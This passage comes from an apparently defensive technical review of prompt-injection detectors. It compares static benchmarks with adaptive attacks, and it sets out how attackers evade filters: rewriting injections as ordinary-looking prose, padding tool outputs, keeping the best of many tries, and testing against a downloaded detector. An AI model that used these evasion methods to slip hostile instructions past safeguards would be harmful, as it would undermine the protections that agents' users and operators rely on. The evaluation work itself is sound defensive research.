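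They took more care than most to prevent leakage. Many of their 35,000 main texts are paraphrases or disguised versions of others, and they put every version of a text on the same side of the split. They trained three detectors (a word-frequency model and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa) and tested them on additional sets of texts with the threshold at 0.5.

| Test | Word frequencies | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
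|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the ordinary test set | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Harmless texts flagged, ordinary test set | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmless texts flagged, security-related prompts from public collections | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| Harmless texts flagged, prompts written to resemble attacks | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| Harmless texts flagged, attack-like prompts in a new format | 79.2% | 78.3% | 81.1% |
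| Attacks caught, disguised wording | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% |

The detectors flagged few harmless texts in the ordinary test set, but they flagged between 31% and 46% of the harmless prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim chose these prompts because they discuss subjects such as security, system prompts and the behaviour of language models, not because a detector had flagged them. They point out that the rates are not estimates for everyday traffic.

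Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32.1% of the harmless stress-test prompts at 0.9 or higher and 62.8% at 0.1 or lower, with few in between. Shire and Kim tried every threshold. Among those that kept F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or more, DeBERTa's lowest false-positive rate on the public prompts was 22.6%.

Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim had written themselves, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. A developer who tested only on their own lookalikes would have concluded that the fix had worked.

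The high scores on disguised attacks are the weakest evidence in the table. The disguises alter individual characters, for example by swapping letters for similar-looking symbols, and all three kinds also occur in the training data. The scores therefore show that the detectors handle the kinds of disguise they were trained on, but give little information about how they would handle new kinds.

Changes in subject matter had mixed effects. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 43.5% of those phrased in the language of programming. It also flagged 25.4% of harmless legal passages on average, though this figure varied widely between training runs. A single score for "other domains" would have combined missed attacks with false alarms that block legitimate work.

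### Attacks without instructions

The web-agent benchmark from Liu and colleagues contains 991 malicious text segments from published attacks. Two people checked each segment and found an explicit instruction in 601 of them. The other 390 are meant to mislead the agent in other ways, such as with an image caption that gives the wrong price for a product. The benchmark also has 2,707 harmless segments of the same types, which makes it harder for a detector to score well just by recognizing the type of text, such as a caption or an email. The table gives detection rates for three detectors. One of them, PromptArmor, uses GPT-4o to judge whether a text contains an injection.

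| Malicious text | Segments | PromptArmor | Prompt Guard 2 | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page text with an instruction (EIA attack) | 62 | 91.9% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Page text without an instruction (EIA attack) | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Captions with an instruction | 94 | 40.4% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Captions without an instruction | 204 | 0% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Pop-ups with an instruction | 216 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
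| Forum posts and issue reports with an instruction | 84 | 60.7% | 0% | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught every page text of the EIA attack that contained an instruction and missed every one that did not. A better classifier might still miss them. A caption with the wrong price looks just like one with the right price, so a detector that reads only the caption can't tell them apart. It would also need the product page or the correct price.

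Text detectors can miss an attack even when it contains an instruction. They missed almost all of the pop-ups, every one of which contains an instruction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text around the instruction. GPT-4o caught 75% of the same pop-ups from screenshots.

The benchmark's AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.61 cover only the four detectors with an adjustable threshold. Three of these examine images. The fourth, a text classifier trained on a language model's vectors, had an AUROC of 0.52 and caught 2.7% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The range excludes PromptArmor, which had the best results on text, because it returns only a yes or no.

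Liu and colleagues also trained this text classifier on one attack at a time. After training on half of the malicious forum posts and issue reports, it caught 90% of the remaining half but no examples of the other attacks. Testing it only on the attack it was trained on would have suggested that little work remained on the detector.

### Uses of a static score

Static tests work well as regression tests, which check whether a new version of a detector can still do what the old one could. The texts must stay exactly the same, and Shire and Kim publish a digital fingerprint of every file so that anyone can detect a change. If an update lowered detection on their 405 disguised attacks from 98.7% to 90%, the detector would miss about 35 more attacks, and the developer could read each one.

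Fixed test sets can also measure false alarms, which do not depend on how attackers respond. DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of harmless texts from one source and 31.4% from another, so the operator's own traffic is a better test than any public benchmark.

Static tests can show which known attacks a detector covers, if researchers report each type separately. This coverage is useful because attackers reuse published attacks. A failure is particularly informative because attackers can evade the detector with the same attack unchanged, for example if it catches none of 186 page texts without instructions.

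Success on a static test is much weaker evidence, because the detection rate is an average over texts the attacker did not choose. DeBERTa missed about five of the 405 disguised attacks. An attacker with a copy of the detector could run all 405 through it and send only those five, which would lower the detection rate from 98.7% to zero without writing anything new. Shire and Kim did not test whether the missed attacks would work on a model, so some of the five might be harmless. But the attacker needs only one that works, and can also write new ones.

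## Why adaptation pushes a detector's ranking towards chance

An adaptive attacker chooses the distribution of attacks, which a static test fixes in advance. Harmless texts keep their scores, so the more the attacker can lower the scores of working attacks into the same range, the worse the detector's ranking becomes.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, includes both static and adaptive tests. The static part runs each injection as written. The adaptive part, BrowseSafe-Adapt, starts with the same injection. If the injection fails, a "critic" examines the record of the agent's actions, and a "generator" uses that analysis to rewrite the injection. The test environment returns to the same state before each try, so only the injected text changes.

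### The attacker's problem

An injection has to pass the detector and still make the model act. Let s(x) be the suspicion score of a text x, and w(x) the chance that the model does what the attacker wants after reading it. The attacker's problem is then

minimise s(x), subject to w(x) ≥ w₀

where w₀ is the lowest chance of success the attacker will accept. An attacker who knows the filter's threshold t, or can find it by trial, has an easier version. Any text that scores no higher than t passes, so the attacker can use the remaining freedom to make the injection work as often as possible:

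maximise w(x), subject to s(x) ≤ t

The attacks in most static test sets were written to make w(x) high, often before the detector under test existed, and were not chosen to make s(x) low.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes a version of this problem for spam filters. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam email that gets through and incurs a penalty for each change to it. The spammer finds the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets an email past the filter, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the gain. The penalty takes the place of the condition on w(x), since a spammer will not change an email so much that it no longer sells anything.

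The filter was naive Bayes, then the standard method for spam. It adds up the evidence from each word:

score = log(prior odds of spam) + Σ log(P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | genuine))

Because the score is a sum, the spammer can leave the suspicious words in place and outweigh them by adding words typical of genuine email. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam emails and 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list, allowing the spammer to change up to 20 words per email.

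| Spam sent | Missed by the ordinary filter, of 481 | Missed by a filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94 | – |
| Words added | 481 | 93 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter caught about 80% of the unchanged spam and none of the spam with added words. It raised the same two false alarms in both tests because the genuine messages had not changed. The other filter checks whether each email could be a disguised version of likely spam, and it fully offset the effect of the added words. But it had an unrealistic advantage, because it was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the spammer still assumed the old filter was in place.

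When the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other, the contest over added words never reached a stable outcome. Words that looked innocent in one round became suspicious once they filled the spam. The spammer then stopped using them, and they began to look innocent again.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that real attackers don't know the filter perfectly, and studied attackers who first have to learn about it.

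Image classifiers later had the same trouble. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it, and by 2017 several research groups had proposed detectors for such images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of these detectors and evaded them all. On handwritten digits, two of the detectors caught at least 98% of adversarial images that weren't designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner made images to fool both the classifier and the detector, they succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than fooling the classifier alone required.

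Their method combines the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra class for adversarial images, so that a standard attack can try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. They warn that the most obvious formulation of the attacker's goal often fails, which makes a detector look far more robust than it is.

Text is harder to search than images. Nasr and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects on a language model, and that gradient-based attacks are still unreliable. They recommend working on the text directly, by proposing new wordings and keeping the ones that do best.

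### How far the scores have to move

In the two-bell-curve model, suppose the attack scores start centred three standard deviations above the harmless ones, and rewriting lowers every attack's score by the same amount. The threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on the harmless texts.

| Attack scores lowered by | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.921 | 37% |
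| 2 | 0.760 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.04% |

The filter misses most attacks long before the ranking reaches chance. After a shift of 2, a random attack still outscores a random harmless text about three-quarters of the time, but 91% of attacks pass. A shift of 3 makes the two curves coincide, so the detector flags attacks and harmless texts equally often. A larger shift takes AUROC below 0.5, because attacks then tend to score lower than harmless texts.

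The ten-text example shows the same thing with individual scores. The harmless texts keep their scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The attacks, which used to score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, now score 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.04 after rewriting. They outscore five, four, three and one of the harmless texts respectively, so the attack wins in 13 of the 24 pairs:

AUROC = 13/24 ≈ 0.54

Before the attackers adapted, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.875. Adaptation lowers its average precision from 0.854 to 0.486, where chance is about 0.4. A threshold that allowed no false alarms used to catch two of the four attacks. It now catches none, because a harmless text has the highest score.

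Attackers don't have to lower every score equally. An attacker who sees only verdicts has little reason to keep revising a text that already passes. Suppose, in the bell-curve model, that every attack above the 1% threshold moves to just below it and the rest don't change. The detector then catches no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but its AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.977, because an attack just below the threshold still scores higher than 99% of harmless texts. So a high AUROC on adapted attacks doesn't prove that a filter still blocks them.

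AUROC falls all the way to chance only if attacks' scores drop much further than they need to in order to avoid being flagged. This can happen when the attacker sees the scores and keeps lowering them. It can also happen by accident with a detector that rarely gives middling scores, such as Shire and Kim's DeBERTa model, because an attack it stops flagging may score as low as ordinary texts.

### Choosing among many tries

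An attacker can get a low score without knowing how to lower one, by writing many versions of an attack and keeping the best. If the detector catches each version with probability p, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of k versions passes is

1 − pᵏ

If a detector catches each version of an attack independently with probability 0.75, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. If it catches each version with probability 0.99, the chance is about 10% with ten versions and 63% with a hundred.

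Selection also worsens the ranking. In the bell-curve model with d = 3, if the attacker keeps the lowest-scoring of ten independent versions of an attack, AUROC falls from 0.983 to about 0.90, and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 75% to about 6%. The ten versions come from the same distribution as before, so these drops don't require the attacker to get better at writing attacks.

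A detector that catches one version of an attack is more likely to catch the next, because the versions share a goal and often much of their wording. Suppose a detector always catches half of all attacks, however the attacker words them, and catches each version of the other half with probability 0.5. It still catches 75% of single tries, but an attacker who makes ten tries gets at least one through only about 50% of the time, compared with 94% if the tries were independent.

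*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives a rough sense of the effect's size in practice, though it tested detectors of machine-written text, not injections. At a 1% false-positive rate, a trained detector from OpenAI caught all the machine-written passages in the test, and about 92% after another program had paraphrased them. When the attacker made ten paraphrases of each passage and kept the one with the lowest score, the detector caught 80%. If the detection results for the ten paraphrases had been independent, it would have caught about 43% (0.92¹⁰).

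A version that passes the detector must also work on the model. If 40% of the passing versions work, a single try against the detector with p = 0.75 succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Ten independent tries then give a 65% chance of at least one success. The calculation also assumes that failures have no consequences for the attacker. An operator who blocks an account after three flagged texts limits the tries on the live system, but cannot stop an attacker from testing versions on a downloaded copy of the detector.

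### Attacks that drop a cue

A detector's AUROC can fall to 0.5 because the attacker has removed the feature that the detector relies on, while leaving other differences that another detector could use. It can also fall to 0.5 because the attack has become so much like ordinary text that no detector could tell the two apart from the text alone.

The paraphrasing experiments are an example of an attack removing a cue that a detector relies on. DetectGPT, which uses a language model's probabilities to judge whether a machine wrote a text, had an AUROC of 0.965 on the original passages and 0.598 on the paraphrases. But OpenAI's trained detector still caught about 92% of the paraphrased passages at a 1% false-positive rate, so the paraphrases could still be distinguished from human writing. A detector based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, did better on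 the paraphrases than on the originals, though it was poor on both. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* suggests that the trained detectors may have done well partly because they had seen the same human-written passages in training.

In their length test, Abbasi and colleagues found the same effect in detectors of hijacked agents. They appended 1,200 characters to the injected tool output in each attacked AgentDrift session and left every threshold unchanged. They measured only scores, not whether the attacks still worked.

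| Detector | Attacked sessions caught | After padding |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and tool counts | 77.1% | 3.3% |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Step embeddings | 79.6% | 53.1% |

Padding a session works much like adding words to a spam email. For the first two detectors, extra length lowers the score whatever else the session contains. The step-embedding detector uses the text, and its ranking worsened much less. AlignmentCheck does not take the tool outputs as input, so padding a recorded session could not change its score.

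The effect of padding depends on what the detector has learned. Within AgentDojo, where the relationship between length and attacks is reversed, padding made the detector based on behaviour and tool counts catch slightly more attacks.

When attackers drop a cue that a detector relies on, its developer can retrain it or add a second detector that relies on something else, so that an attack has to pass both. Nasr and colleagues got attacks past combinations of several detectors and concluded that adding more does not solve the underlying problem. But as the detectors together pick up more differences between attacks and ordinary text, an attack must resemble ordinary text more closely to pass.

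### Attacks that read like ordinary text

Many of the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues found were not obviously harmful and showed no clear intent to override the user's instructions. One that got past Protect AI's detector reads like a routine note about office procedure. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector cannot flag such texts, especially out of context, without raising many more false alarms.

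*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* proves a limit that holds for any two distributions of text, including attacks and harmless texts. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between them. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a random attack belongs to the set and the probability that a random harmless text does. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

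The texts that a detector flags at a given threshold are one such set, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV:

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The true-positive rate also cannot exceed 1. The ROC curve therefore lies on or below a line that starts at height TV on the left, rises parallel to the diagonal, and becomes flat when it reaches the top. The only area above this line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting it from the whole square gives

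AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

No detector that sees only the text can do better than these values:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

If the distributions of attacks and harmless texts overlap by 80%, their total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 and no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. A detector can catch 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate only if the overlap is at most 11%.

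Dropping a cue lowers one detector's performance but leaves this ceiling unchanged, whereas making attacks resemble ordinary text lowers the ceiling itself. An AUROC well below 0.5 is a sign that attacks still differ detectably from ordinary text, because the detector tends to score them as less suspicious. Reversing the scores of a detector with an AUROC of 0.24 would give 0.76, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.31.

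Nobody knows the TV between working injections and ordinary text in an agent's inbox. According to the same paper, estimating TV between text distributions from a finite sample is extremely hard, so the bound explains how detection could become impossible without showing that it will.

The bound also assumes that the detector has only the text. A colleague and an attacker could use exactly the same words to request that the meeting notes be sent to a new address. The two cases differ in who wrote the request and what the user asked the agent to do. If the detector also receives that context, the relevant TV is between combinations of text and context, and it is at least as high as the TV between the texts alone. The ceiling therefore cannot fall, but a real detector may still do worse with the extra input, as Sheltron did at a 1% false-positive rate when Liu gave it the user's request.

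*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) raises another objection, that a detector can judge several texts from one source together. As the number of independent texts grows, TV between the two kinds of collection approaches 1 exponentially fast. In the bell-curve model, a detector with d = 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.64 on single texts and 0.92 when it adds up its scores over 16 independent texts from one source.

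The best possible detector, which ranks texts by how much more likely they are under one distribution than under the other, does not always reach the AUROC bound, although the paper states that it does. For two bell curves with d = 1, TV is 0.38 and the bound is 0.81, but this detector's AUROC is 0.76.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* replies that sentences in one document are usually correlated, and that a detector often cannot get more samples. An injection filter has the same problem because an attacker may plant only one text among many harmless ones. But an attacker who tries many times on a live system does supply more samples, and an operator who can tell that they come from the same source could judge them together.

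### Does a working attack have to look suspicious?

A working injection must contain something that makes the model act, because otherwise the model would treat it as ordinary text and the attack would fail. A detector might be able to look for that something. If so, the condition w(x) ≥ w₀ would keep the scores of working attacks high however long the attacker searches.

The condition does make evasion harder. In the spam experiment, adding words, which left the original message intact, got all 481 emails past the ordinary filter. Replacing words with synonyms, which limits the changes to ones that roughly keep the meaning, got 408 through.

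*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that injections rewritten to evade a detector worked about half as often as the originals, or less. It used an automated search to rewrite injections as innocuous prose, kept the versions that a detector passed with high confidence, and tested them on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The original injections worked 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the versions selected against Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8% for those selected against ProtectAI v2.

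Even so, rewriting turned 15.4% of all the injections into attacks that Prompt Guard 2 confidently passed and the model followed (95% interval 8.8% to 23.1%). For ProtectAI v2, it was 16.5%. A success rate of about one in six is enough for an attacker who can try several injections.

Whatever makes a model act can be common in harmless text, contrary to what the objection assumes. Users often ask agents to follow instructions in documents, such as the items on a to-do list or a colleague's request in an email. A model that can do this will respond to an ordinary-sounding instruction, and a detector that flagged every such instruction would block much of the agent's work. The condition that an attack must work keeps scores high only if the detector measures something that working attacks need and harmless texts lack.

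*BASIS* comes closer to this than a text classifier does. It combines a probe that estimates whether an injection is present with another that estimates whether it will succeed. Attacks tuned to evade the first probe often still worked on the model, but they did not reliably evade the two probes together, because an attack that still works gives the second probe something to detect. The protection was weaker when the attacker targeted the second probe directly, so even a signal tied to success can be manipulated.

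The success rates in *Confidently Wrong* probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Its search chose rewrites for their low detector scores and tested them on the model only afterwards, so it could discard a rewrite that worked and keep one that scored lower but didn't. Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks that both evaded the detector and worked on the model, and these succeeded far more often against detectors from the same two developers.

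## What experiments with adaptive attackers found about text filters

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on four text filters. Three are small classifiers (Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and PIGuard), and the fourth is Google's closed product Model Armor. With a strong general-purpose model behind the filter, the attacks succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard and in at least 90% against each of the others.

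### Four filters and an automated search

The test used 80 cases from AgentDojo's chat, travel and office environments. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending an email to an outsider. For every case, an automated search could query the protected agent up to 800 times. It received the agent's output, the filter's suspicion score and the filter's verdict, and used them to revise the injection. An attack succeeded if any of the tries reached the attacker's goal. For comparison, Nasr and colleagues also ran AgentDojo's main ready-made attack, which never changes. These are the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

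| Filter | User tasks completed | ASR, static attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The median leaves out cases in which the search never succeeded. The figures for Protect AI also leave out some attack goals, because the filter misclassified the attacker's target secret as an attack and removed it.

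With 80 cases, an attack success rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval from about 81% to 95%, so the test is too small to rank Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor. PIGuard probably did resist the search better than the others, since its interval runs from about 60% to 80%. It also had the largest difference between the two kinds of attack, stopping the static attack in every case but failing against the search in most.

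PIGuard also hindered the agent, which completed 39% of its tasks with the filter and 74% without it. Some of PIGuard's resistance to attack may consist of false alarms. AgentDojo's injections sit inside longer tool outputs, and if the harmless part of an output is enough to trigger the filter, rewording the injection may not help the attacker. In Liu's test, PIGuard caught almost no static AgentDojo attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, so an operator who raised its threshold to get a tolerable false-positive rate would probably lose most of the protection. Nasr and colleagues likewise doubt that the filters' small gains would survive such tuning. Prompt Guard had little effect on the agent's work, but it also did little to hinder the search for a successful attack.

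Running the same search on other models shows that the result depends heavily on the agent behind the filter. Meta SecAlign, in the last column, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers trained to resist injections.

| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 96% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 95% |
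| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 64% |

The static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no filter, so its 0% success rate behind each of the four filters doesn't show whether any of them helped. Protect AI's filter appears to make GPT-5 Mini slightly easier to attack with the adaptive search. The excluded goals may explain this, or it may be chance, since results vary a lot between runs of the search.

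Nasr and colleagues think that catching the harmless-looking injections would cause many more false alarms. They base this on reading the attacks and on the false alarms the filters already raise. They did not vary the filters' thresholds to measure the trade-off, so the size of the increase is unknown.

### The human competition

People attacked some of the same defences in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote injections by hand and submitted them one at a time. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran, but nobody told them that a defence might be in place.

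The detailed results cover two of the four filters, Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector, each tested on a single AgentDojo case with six models or model settings. Across all the defences, human participants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. In each, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could each start a scenario afresh, while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them solved 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

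The share of submissions that succeeded is harder to interpret, because it depends on what participants chose to submit as well as on the filter. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard. The rate was higher with the filter for five of the six models. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have made the agents more vulnerable to injections. Participants may have reused working attacks across challenges, and because the prizes rewarded short injections, they had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions of attacks that already worked.

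### Static and adaptive attacks on two smaller models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026) tested seven defences against five static and six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, using two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two of the defences, Prompt Guard and PIGuard, are text filters. The adaptive attackers saw how the agent behaved from start to finish, but not the model's internals. Four of the six adaptive attacks had budgets of between 80 and 260 queries per case.

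For each defence, the paper reports the highest success rate among static attacks and the highest among adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones across the seven defences. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. The table gives the Qwen3-4B results for the two filters and for an agent with no defence.

| Defence | Highest ASR, static | Highest ASR, adaptive | Mean ASR, static | Mean ASR, adaptive |
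|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.3% | 33.8% |

PIGuard cut the average success rate of the five static attacks by nine tenths, but made no measurable difference to the average for the six adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the most successful adaptive attack worked in 35.0% of cases both with PIGuard and with no defence.

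Prompt Guard's results against static attacks depended heavily on the wording of the attack. It reduced the success rate to zero for two of the five attacks, including one that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions, but another still succeeded in 31.2% of cases. This fits the filter's narrow focus on explicit override attempts.

The static and adaptive columns are not directly comparable. The static rates come from 420 cases and the adaptive rates from 40, which were chosen mainly because a static attack had already worked on the undefended model. That makes them easier targets. The highest attack success rate against the undefended agent, which had no filter to evade, rose by 11.3 points between the two columns. Against PIGuard it rose by 44.3 points, so easier cases and stronger attacks on the model probably explain only a minor part of that increase.

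A rate of 50.0% on 40 cases means 20 successes, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 65%. Taking the highest of six such rates also tends to select one that is high by chance, which inflates results from 40 cases more than results from 420. The paper also proposes a competing defence, a model trained to check its actions against the user's request, so poor results for other defences favour its own. But its finding on PIGuard agrees with the 49% to 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured on larger models.

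### Forum posts rewritten by hand

All these results are attack success rates for a filter and a model together, but Liu and colleagues measured how an adaptive attack changed a detector's own true-positive rate. They took 84 malicious forum posts and issue reports in their benchmark, which came from a published attack, and rewrote them by hand to remove the explicit instructions while keeping the attacker's intent. PromptArmor, the detector that uses GPT-4o as a judge, caught 70.2% of the originals and 35.7% of the rewrites.

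On 84 texts, detections fell from 59 to 30, a drop too large to be chance. The size of the drop is less certain, because PromptArmor's detection rate on the same attack is 60.7% in the benchmark's main results, which would make the drop 25 points instead of 35.

The harmless texts did not change. PromptArmor flagged 0.25% of harmless comments and issue reports, or about two out of 806. Because it returns only a yes or no, its ranking measures follow from these two rates:

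| | Original posts | Rewritten posts |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 70.2% | 35.7% |
| FPR | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| AUROC of the verdicts | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| AP of the verdicts (chance 0.09) | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The AP is calculated on the 84 posts and 806 harmless texts combined. The paper doesn't report the AUROC or the AP. Both suggest that PromptArmor still ranked the rewritten posts well above chance, although it missed almost two thirds of them.

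This was a mild form of adaptation. The rewriting used knowledge of what detectors look for but no feedback or repeated tries, and Liu and colleagues say they tested no attacks optimised against the detectors. A search could have lowered the detection rate further. However, they don't report how often the rewritten posts succeeded against an agent, and removing the instructions may have made some of them useless to an attacker.

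### Sixty-four attempts on web pages

BrowseSafe-Adapt, the adaptive part of *BrowseSafe++*, is the largest of these experiments. It tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks each, with up to 64 attack attempts per task, starting with the original injection. Feedback after a failed attempt included a list of the conditions the attack had not met.

None of the seven agents had a filter. The original injections succeeded 0.49% to 4.00% of the time, depending on the agent. After the adaptive search, the success rates were 30.66% to 95.41%. The original rate was a poor guide to the final one. Kimi K2 followed only 0.59% of the original injections, compared with 2.05% for Claude Sonnet 5, but Kimi K2 had the highest final rate and Sonnet 5 the lowest. In a test with only fixed attacks, a filter can therefore appear to protect an agent that would have resisted them anyway.

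Another test put a filter, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of one of the agents, which ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. BrowseSafe-Guard is a text detector with 0.8 billion parameters that the benchmark's own team trained on the benchmark's training pages. When it flagged a page, the agent received a notice that the page had been blocked and continued with the task. Information about the filter reached the search through the agent's run. The feedback the paper describes does not include a suspicion score.

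| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| ASR within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| ASR within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |
| Mean attempts (64 if none succeeded) | 9.73 | 16.98 |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections and flagged 6.93% of clean pages. Even so, 60.35% of the attacks succeeded within eight attempts. The filter mainly prolonged the attacker's search, which had succeeded on 862 of the 1,024 tasks by the end.

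The filter helped more when the attacker wanted the agent to take an action than when the attacker wanted to change its answer. It cut the final attack success rate from 82.13% to 66.67% for goals that required changing an application's state, such as altering a file or sending a message, and from 98.00% to 91.29% for goals that only affected the answer. In 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

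These results all used a threshold that flags about 7% of clean pages. On the text format used in this test, the filter also has a stricter setting with a false-positive rate of 0.88%. The paper's F1 score at that setting implies the filter catches about 84% of the original injections. The adaptive search did not use this setting, which would presumably have stopped fewer attacks.

### Why attack success does not give AUROC

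A success rate of 90% against a filter may look like proof that the filter ranks attacks no better than chance. It isn't, because attack success also depends on whether the model obeys the attacks that pass. If an attack has to pass the filter to work, the success rate for a single try is

ASR = (1 − TPR) × c

where c is the share of passing attacks that the model follows. Two very different filters can produce the same result. In this example, both have thresholds at a 1% false-positive rate, and filter A follows the bell-curve model with d = 3.

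| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.500 |
| Attacks that pass the filter | 25% | 99% |
| Passing attacks that the model follows | 100% | 25% |
| ASR, one try | 25% | 25% |
| ASR, best of ten independent tries | 94% | 94% |

Suppose filter A ranks attacks above harmless text almost perfectly but protects a model that readily follows injected instructions, while filter B scores texts at random but protects a model that usually ignores such instructions. Attacks could succeed equally often against both systems, so the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which filter is better.

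Multiplying a filter's miss rate by the attack success rate without the filter can underestimate how many attacks get through and succeed. BrowseSafe-Guard missed 5.47% of the original injections. If its misses had been unrelated to which attacks work, the first-try success rate would have fallen from 4.00% to about 0.2%, but it fell only to 1.37%. The filter may have missed working attacks more often than others. Attacks meant to disrupt a task can also succeed when the filter blocks the page, because blocking it disrupts the task. Of the 862 final successes, 14 were on blocked pages.

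Repeated attempts make it even harder to work backwards from a success rate. With the filter in place, attacks succeeded on 60.35% of tasks within eight attempts, 69.63% within 16 and 84.18% within 64. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two rates would have been 84% and above 99.9%. Some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so we can't tell from the final rate how often a typical attempt gets through.

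AUROC also needs scores for both attacks and harmless texts, while attack success uses no harmless texts, and it isn't obvious which attacks to include after a search. BrowseSafe-Guard flagged 94.53% of the original injections but only 14 of the 862 winning ones, or 1.6%. The search kept trying until something worked, and an attack usually has to pass the filter to work, so any filter that an attacker eventually beats would flag close to none of the winning attacks. The two percentages are therefore not a fair comparison of true-positive rates before and after adaptation.

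Among these four studies, only Liu and colleagues report a detector's true-positive rate on both the original and the adapted attacks. None reports AUROC or average precision on both. Abbasi and colleagues also give true-positive rates before and after padding tool outputs, but they did not check that the attacks still worked. The evidence that adaptive attackers get past text filters is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how adaptation affects the filters' ability to rank attacks above benign text.

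### Budgets, feedback and ordinary attackers

The searches rarely needed 800 tries, so the results may still apply to real attackers who get far fewer. In the successful cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 21 to 46 queries to get past a filter, and progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200. In *BrowseSafe++*, eight attempts were enough for most tasks.

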